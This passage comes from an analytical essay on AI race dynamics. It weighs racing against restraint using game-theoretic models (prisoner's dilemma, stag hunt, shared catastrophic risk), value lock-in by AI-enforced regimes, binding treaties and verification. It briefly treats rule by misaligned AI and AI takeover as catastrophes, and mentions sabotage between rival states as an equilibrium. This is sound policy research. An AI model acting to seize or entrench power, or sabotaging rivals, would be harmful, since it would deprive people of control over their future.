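The third is disruption from outside. Hitler's Reich was meant to last a thousand years, but other countries defeated it after 12. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Rebels usually succeed when soldiers or officials join them or stand aside, but a regime with loyal AI forces would not depend on human soldiers or officials. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. Removing the need for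 human supporters may therefore keep a dictator in power longer than ending ageing would.

They conclude that an institution with uncontested power could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. They are most confident of this for a stagnant society on Earth. They are less sure that it could do so for trillions of years, partly because aliens might intervene.

This claim is only about what would be feasible, and there are several reasons to doubt even that. The authors admit they can't rule out every source of drift. An AI might read its constitution differently as it learned more, and the reloaded version would have to learn some of the same things before it could judge a new case. The plan also requires somebody to have solved alignment. If nobody has, the likely alternative is rule by misaligned AI, which already counts as catastrophe in the running example.

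The larger gap is between a ruler's options and their likely choices. Finnveden and colleagues allow that perhaps almost no one would want to build an institution they could not change later. MacAskill is less hopeful, arguing that people who expect to live for centuries have a selfish reason to hold on to power, and that superintelligent advisers would tell them how. A dictator might not need surveillance, because a regime that designs its citizens can make them approve of it. He accepts that a dictator could give up power or reflect at length, but thinks this is less likely when there are no critics to answer.

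Yet MacAskill expects events this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction and AI takeover. That estimate is an average over every way the century might go, and a world with a single dictator would presumably have much less left undecided in 2100. Neither work gives a probability that a particular rival would make its rule permanent, so a chooser could reasonably put that above or below 51%.

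### Who would do the reforming?

A regime that can change will improve only if people want to improve it. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) considers what it would take for later generations to call off a harmful settlement of space. Those generations would need good values and a good understanding of the consequences, and they would have to act on moral reasons even when there was a great deal of money to be made. They would also have to stop every group from going ahead without them, and a little progress on each of these conditions would not be enough.

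People who met such a high standard would probably have settled space fairly decently anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious rulers, and those rulers are the least likely to stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore consider option value "probably fairly moderate", although they support reducing extinction risk for other reasons. Rozendal takes a similar view in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*.

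In the earlier case of a future worth 1 or −1, a 50% chance that later generations could learn the truth and stop seems to be worth 0.25. But if that 50% is the average of a 90% chance in the good future and a 10% chance in the bad one, it is worth only 0.05, because being able to stop helps only in the bad future.

The same mistake can make restraint look better when racing is. Suppose the rival's world is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1, and that the better regime would certainly reform while the worse one never would. The average v is 0.5 and the chance of reform is 50%, so the simple formula gives the rival's victory a value of 0.75, which makes restraint narrowly better. But reform happens only in the world already worth 0.9, where it adds just 0.1. The rival's victory is therefore worth 0.55, and racing is clearly better.

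Lukas Gloor, quoted in the EA Forum post, raises a related objection to leaving the problem of suffering to our descendants. He argues that if wise and careful people end up in charge, they will already have averted most of the bad futures. He worries more about an accident that takes us past a point of no return before anyone has finished thinking. DiGiovanni, also quoted there, adds that groups that settled distant stars before reflecting together might be too far apart to coordinate afterwards.

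Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, since our descendants may discover considerations that change our whole assessment. Another commenter observed that the argument works best when the person keeping the options open will also be the one using them. A supporter of racing who distrusts the rival's rulers has little reason to value the choices those rulers would make later.

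### The preferred side can make its mistakes permanent

If we don't know what is good, neither does the side we would prefer to win the AI race. If Americans in 1850 had been able to fix their country's moral views forever, slavery might never have ended. MacAskill worries that moral views could become fixed even without a dictator. New generations have often dropped their parents' errors, but parents who can choose their children's values may pass those errors on. People might also face social pressure to alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their community's beliefs.

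Suppose the preferred side in the race would build a future worth 1 without open-ended reflection, its rival would build one worth 0.5, and open-ended reflection would lead to one worth 3.

| Chance that the preferred side's world stays open | Chance that the rival's does | Rival's victory relative to the preferred side's | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.50 | Racing |
| 20% | 20% | 0.71 | Racing |
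| 60% | 60% | 0.91 | Restraint |
| 60% | 20% | 0.45 | Racing |

If both sides are equally likely to stay open, restraint is better when that chance is above about 24%. If the preferred side is much more likely to stay open, racing is better. The more valuable the undiscovered future is, the less the two sides' present values matter, and the ratio approaches the rival's chance of staying open divided by the preferred side's. Someone who is very unsure what is good should therefore care less about which side has the better ideology today and more about which side would notice if it were wrong.

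This might well favour a democracy, but racing could make the democracy itself less open. Finnveden and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause much upheaval in a short time, so leaders may build very stable institutions merely to stay safe and in control during their own lives. A hurried winner would have less time to consider what those institutions should protect. If the preferred side has a 50% chance of staying open under restraint and the rival has a 25% chance either way, racing is better unless it reduces the preferred side's chance below about 44%.

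### Restraint, a bound victory and delay

Restraint keeps options open by making catastrophe less likely, but it doesn't by itself stop the eventual winner from closing them. The preferred side could instead promise, before it wins, to share power. Another approach is to delay lock-in, whoever wins.

The next table again assumes that reflection leads to a future worth 3. At first, the preferred side's world has a 30% chance of staying open and the rival's has a 10% chance. A binding promise raises the preferred side's chance to 60%, and a general delay raises both chances by 30 percentage points.

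| Measure | Chance of staying open (preferred, rival) | Restraint | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, 10% | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Preferred side binds itself | 60%, 10% | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Lock-in delayed on both sides | 60%, 40% | 1.67 | 1.69 |

With these numbers, either measure adds more value than switching between racing and restraint. Binding only the preferred side strengthens the case for racing, because that side's victory becomes more valuable. Delay almost removes racing's advantage, and restraint would be better if the rival's chance rose above about 45%. If racing left no time to arrange a delay, the choice would be between restraint with delay, at 1.67, and racing with a binding promise, at 1.50.

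The promise has to bind a winner who might later be able to ignore everyone else. The technology that could make tyranny permanent might also help enforce the promise. MacAskill describes treaties in which two countries build all their military and police AIs to uphold the agreement, and each checks the other's systems. That would need much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, and both sides would have to agree before either had won.

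A treaty that nobody could ever change would also close off options. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist all changes except those made through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Even a right to vote keeps few options open if those in power can design the voters.

*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes delay through a temporary ban on settling or claiming space, and through treaties that lapse unless their members renew them, especially treaties on digital minds and space resources. There may be little time to enact a ban. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and to the galaxies beyond. If the first to arrive can hold a system forever, a ban enacted after the race may be too late.

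*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series that includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*, calls the series' arguments "surprisingly robust" but suggests that many of the proposed measures would fail or have no effect. That doubt applies especially to delay, because delay needs an enforcer, which again raises Caplan's worry about world government. A renewal clause protects against permanent rule by the enforcer only while the members are still strong enough to refuse renewal.

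## What if both sides are cautious?

A delay would need far less enforcement if neither side wanted to end it early. We can't tell from the running example whether either side would want to, because its probabilities hold the rival's behaviour fixed. Real rivals respond to each other, and the rival's leaders may be as afraid of catastrophe as anyone on the preferred side.

### A dilemma or a stag hunt?

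People who think nobody can stop the race often call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back together than race together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Ikaxas, 2026) disputes the comparison. Ikaxas, a philosophy teacher who writes under that username, published it on LessWrong in August, partly in reply to the writer Hunter Ash. Ash had argued that AI can't have the deterrent that nuclear weapons have. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but for those who fear AI, building it is the same as firing it. A side that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

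In Ikaxas's model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If neither builds, nothing changes. W is the gain from winning, D is the loss from catastrophe, and P is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Losing to a rival whose AI works as intended costs as much as winning gains, and if both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first. The average payoffs for one side are:

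| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − P)·W − P·D |
| Build | (1 − P)·W − P·D | −P·D |

Against a rival that pauses, building is worthwhile only if (1 − P)·W is greater than P·D, which means that P is below

**W / (W + D)**

Below this threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, mutual pausing is stable because neither side can gain by building alone. Mutual building is also stable, since a side that paused alone would lose the race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other.

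If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. It drops to 10% if D is 9 times W, and to 1% if D is 99 times W. Ikaxas considers the ninefold ratio conservative and points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. However, P is the chance that a side loses control when its rival has paused. That side could take its time, so its P might be well below estimates for the world as it is.

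If both sides become more cautious, a stable pause becomes possible at a lower level of danger. The threshold is 1 minus the value of a lasting pause, on the running example's scale where one's own victory is worth 1 and catastrophe 0. If each side values such a pause at 0.5, the threshold is 50%. With the square-root curve, the pause counts for 0.71 and the threshold falls to 29%. With the cube-root curve, it falls to 21%.

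How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the threshold, because a side that builds alone can't lose, but it does affect how much trust a pause requires. If P is 20% and D is 9 times W, a side should pause if it thinks the rival is more than 44% likely to pause too. If losing would be as bad as catastrophe, that figure rises to 80%. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties is about this kind of trust. He thinks any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable, because racing ahead would be so tempting and each side would be so afraid of the other doing it.

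### How much is there to win?

One commenter objected that W could be at least as large as D, because the winner might get to use the whole reachable universe for its own purposes. A permanent pause would then be worth very little compared with winning, and the threshold would be close to 100%. The commenter doubted that real leaders think this way, but said they might have a more personal motive, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. Ikaxas replied that most government decision-makers weren't considering this, though company chiefs might be. The commenter expected the government decision-makers to start considering it at about the time they took extinction seriously.

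A temporary pause gives up much less than a permanent one, because each side can still win the universe later. But its rival might win instead, so the value of the rival's victory matters again. Suppose that after a pause each side has an even chance of winning, with only a 5% risk of catastrophe. If each side values the other's victory at v = 0.8, the pause is stable when P is above about 15%. The threshold rises to 29% if v is 0.5, and to over 50% if v is 0. Ikaxas's claim that fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma therefore holds only if the pause is permanent.

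In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. According to a follow-up comment, if the loser's AI could cause one too, pausing might be better even against a rival that builds. If D is 9 times W and the two systems are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, independently of each other, pausing is better whatever the rival does once P exceeds about 11%. If the loser's system is half as likely to cause one, the threshold is about 22%.

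### When the shared risk cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much bleaker conclusion, which is that no amount of fear will stop the race. In his model, two sides compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins W if the system is safe. The other side gets little or nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same loss D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

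Deploying first: (1 − P)·W − P·D − I

Coming second: −P·D

The term P·D appears in both, so it cancels when a side compares them, and deploying first is better whenever (1 − P)·W exceeds I. Suppose P is 10%, I is 1 and D is 100. Each side will then race for any prize above 1.1, although deploying has a positive expected value for the winner only if the prize is above 12.2. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the sides still race for any prize above 1.1, but the upper figure becomes 112. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore leaves both sides just as willing to race, while widening the range of prizes for which they expect racing to make them worse off.

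The same cancellation occurs in Ikaxas's table. If the rival builds, building is better than pausing by (1 − P)·W, however large D is. So in both models, building is the better response to a rival that is certain to build. The models differ in what happens when a side waits. In Ikaxas's model both sides can pause, and if they do there is no catastrophe, but in Tan's model, if one side waits, the rival deploys. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so each side should take the other's acceleration as given.

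Tan's result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If there is a 10% chance that nobody deploys when one side waits, waiting avoids a tenth of the expected loss. Racing is then justified only if the prize is above 2.2 when D is 100, or above 12.2 when D is 1,000, so fear of catastrophe again deters racing, though weakly. The result also depends on the catastrophe being equally likely whichever side deploys. Tan assumes that safety improves with time, but he compares leading and following at the same moment, which leaves out any safety gained by waiting.

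Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, consider the choice before a race begins. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. Finishing first is worth A and finishing second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. A country that develops normally while the other accelerates has a chance x, below 50%, of finishing first. Mutual restraint is stable if

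c > (0.5 − x)·(A − B)

As in the running example, a country is weighing the added danger against a higher chance of a better winner. If x is 30% and finishing first is better by 0.5, the shared loss has to be above 0.10.

In another version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier if normal development brings larger benefits in the meantime, but those benefits matter less as AGI gets closer. If the chance that it arrives in the next round rises from 10% to 50%, the benefits have to be nine times as large to outweigh the same temptation to accelerate. If companies are now close to automating AI research, restraint is harder to sustain than it would have been a few years ago.

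Tan's assumption that the rival will carry on describes the present fairly well, but it is less reliable as a prediction, because the purpose of an agreement would be to change what the rival does. He also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, since the prize would be as large as before. The calls for restraint after the OpenAI incident are some evidence against this, although calling for restraint is much easier than practising it.

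### Two cautious sides in the running example

Letting both sides choose turns the running example into a game. Suppose each values its own victory at 1 and the other's at 0.5. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each again has an even chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe might then be 20%, if each racer adds 5 percentage points, or stay at 15%, if the second racer adds nothing.

| | Straight line | Cube-root curve |
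|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.675 | 0.807 |
| Race while the other holds back | 0.7225 | 0.797 |
| Hold back while the other races | 0.5525 | 0.727 |
| Both race, 20% risk | 0.60 | 0.717 |
| Both race, 15% risk | 0.6375 | 0.762 |

Two sides that maximize expected value are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

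Two sides with the cube-root curve don't want to race alone, so mutual restraint is stable. If one side races anyway, the other's response depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If it adds 5 points, the other side still holds back. If it adds nothing, the other side races too. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each side needs to trust the other to hold back, and a race that has already started may continue even though both sides are cautious.

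### Choosing how much safety to give up

In these models a side either races or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that most later models build on, instead lets each team choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Each team starts with some level of capability, and the more safety it chooses, the worse it performs. The best-performing team wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster is. The report's most surprising result is that if the teams are hostile enough, the danger rises as they learn more about each other's capabilities.

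*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft published by GovAI, finds that this result depends on some extreme assumptions. In the original model, even a tiny lead guarantees victory, so teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. If luck also affects who wins, they gain less by doing so. Teams that discover they are far apart also compete less. Openness about capabilities therefore often makes everyone safer in races with a moderate amount of luck.

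The original model also assumed that only the winner's system could be dangerous. Emery and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous if more of the risk comes from the losers. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer safety precautions, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' safety work. In Ikaxas's model, a dangerous loser was a reason to pause because players can decline to build and so add no danger. But in Emery and colleagues' model, every team builds and chooses only how carefully.

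*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, combines this kind of race with Jones's model of growth and extinction. A team can overtake the other by using AI more aggressively, but this raises the risk for both. The loser gets a fixed share of the winner's consumption. Growing richer makes both teams more cautious, as it did Jones's planner, and eventually the team that is behind gives up.

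The laggard can give up far too late. In one of Currie's examples, with logarithmic utility and a loser who gets 70% of what the winner gets, the laggard keeps racing until consumption has grown a million-fold. Humanity's chance of survival is then about 25%, compared with 67% under a single planner. If the coefficient of risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, his formula implies that the laggard gives up when consumption is about 3.6 times today's level, and the chance of survival is 88%.

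Fear of catastrophe discourages racing here because overtaking the leader adds to the danger the leader has already created, so the danger doesn't cancel out as it does in Tan's model. The loser also shares in the growth, though Currie himself finds it hard to imagine that the promise of enough GDP for everyone would persuade China not to race.

### When one side fears catastrophe more

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and list differing perceptions as a topic for later work. In practice one side may well be more afraid. For example, P might be 20% in Ikaxas's model, with the cautious side thinking catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good and the bold side thinking it is only equally bad. Their thresholds would then be 10% and 50%. The bold side would gain 0.6·W on average by building while the other paused, so a mutual pause wouldn't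 be stable without enforcement. It would be stable only if P were above the bold side's threshold, however afraid the cautious side was.

Whether the bold side can exploit this depends on how the cautious side responds. In Ikaxas's model, the cautious side would build too if it found out in time. The bold side would then lose 0.2·W on average, so it would have done better to pause.

In the running example, the cautious side may have no such reply. Suppose the cautious side uses the cube-root curve, the bold side maximizes expected value, and a second racer would raise the risk from 15% to 20%. If the bold side races, the cautious side does better by holding back (0.727 compared with 0.717). The bold side can work this out, so it races, which gives it 0.7225 instead of 0.675. It would have held back if it had expected the cautious side to race. Here the cautious side's fear leaves it much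 worse off, and it would benefit from seeming less afraid than it is.

If a second racer adds no risk, the cautious side would respond to the bold side's racing by racing too, and a bold side that expected this would hold back. So the same amount of fear can be exploited when a second racer adds risk, but not when it adds none.

Fear can also make a side race harder. Tan considers a side that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's and expects the rival to deploy anyway. For that side, deploying first has an added benefit, which he calls the "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of causing catastrophe. Suppose D is 100, deployment costs 1, and the side believes that its own system has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe and the rival's has 12%. The premium is then 2, so the side would deploy first even if there were nothing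 to win. The side that most fears catastrophe could therefore be the quickest to race. Both sides could also believe that their own system is the safer one, and at least one of them would be wrong.

The sides may also differ in wealth. In Currie's model, a poorer laggard races harder because it has less to lose. The leader can discourage it from racing by getting further ahead, or by spending more on safety, which makes losing less frightening. Currie suggests that China might demand extra safety measures from the United States in return for not racing, and that this could leave the leader spending more on safety than a single planner would.

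### What verification can change

Verification helps most when the cautious side would respond to cheating. In the example with thresholds of 10% and 50%, the bold side gains 0.6·W if it builds unnoticed and loses 0.2·W if the other side notices in time to build as well. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of detection is above 75%. The cautious side has to detect cheating early, because it can do nothing about it once its rival has won.

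If the cautious side would hold back anyway, seeing the cheating more clearly doesn't help it. It would need a response that adds less danger than racing, such as restricting the rival's access to chips. It might also turn to sabotage, and the rival could do the same. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a simple game between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, even though cooperation would produce the most growth.

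Inspections can also make things worse near the end of a race. Tan expects monitoring to calm a leader when it shows that the rival is far behind. But if the trailing side learns that its rival is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid total defeat. An inspection that confirms nobody is building is therefore safer than one that shows how close each side is to finishing.

He would combine verification with an agreement to share the prize. With P at 10%, I at 1 and D at 100, guaranteeing the loser about 48% of the prize would lead each side to wait until deployment was good for both of them together. The required share gets closer to half as D grows. In the running example, an agreement could do much the same by making defeat more tolerable for the bold side. That side would have no reason to race alone once its own v was above 0.74, however cautious the other side was.
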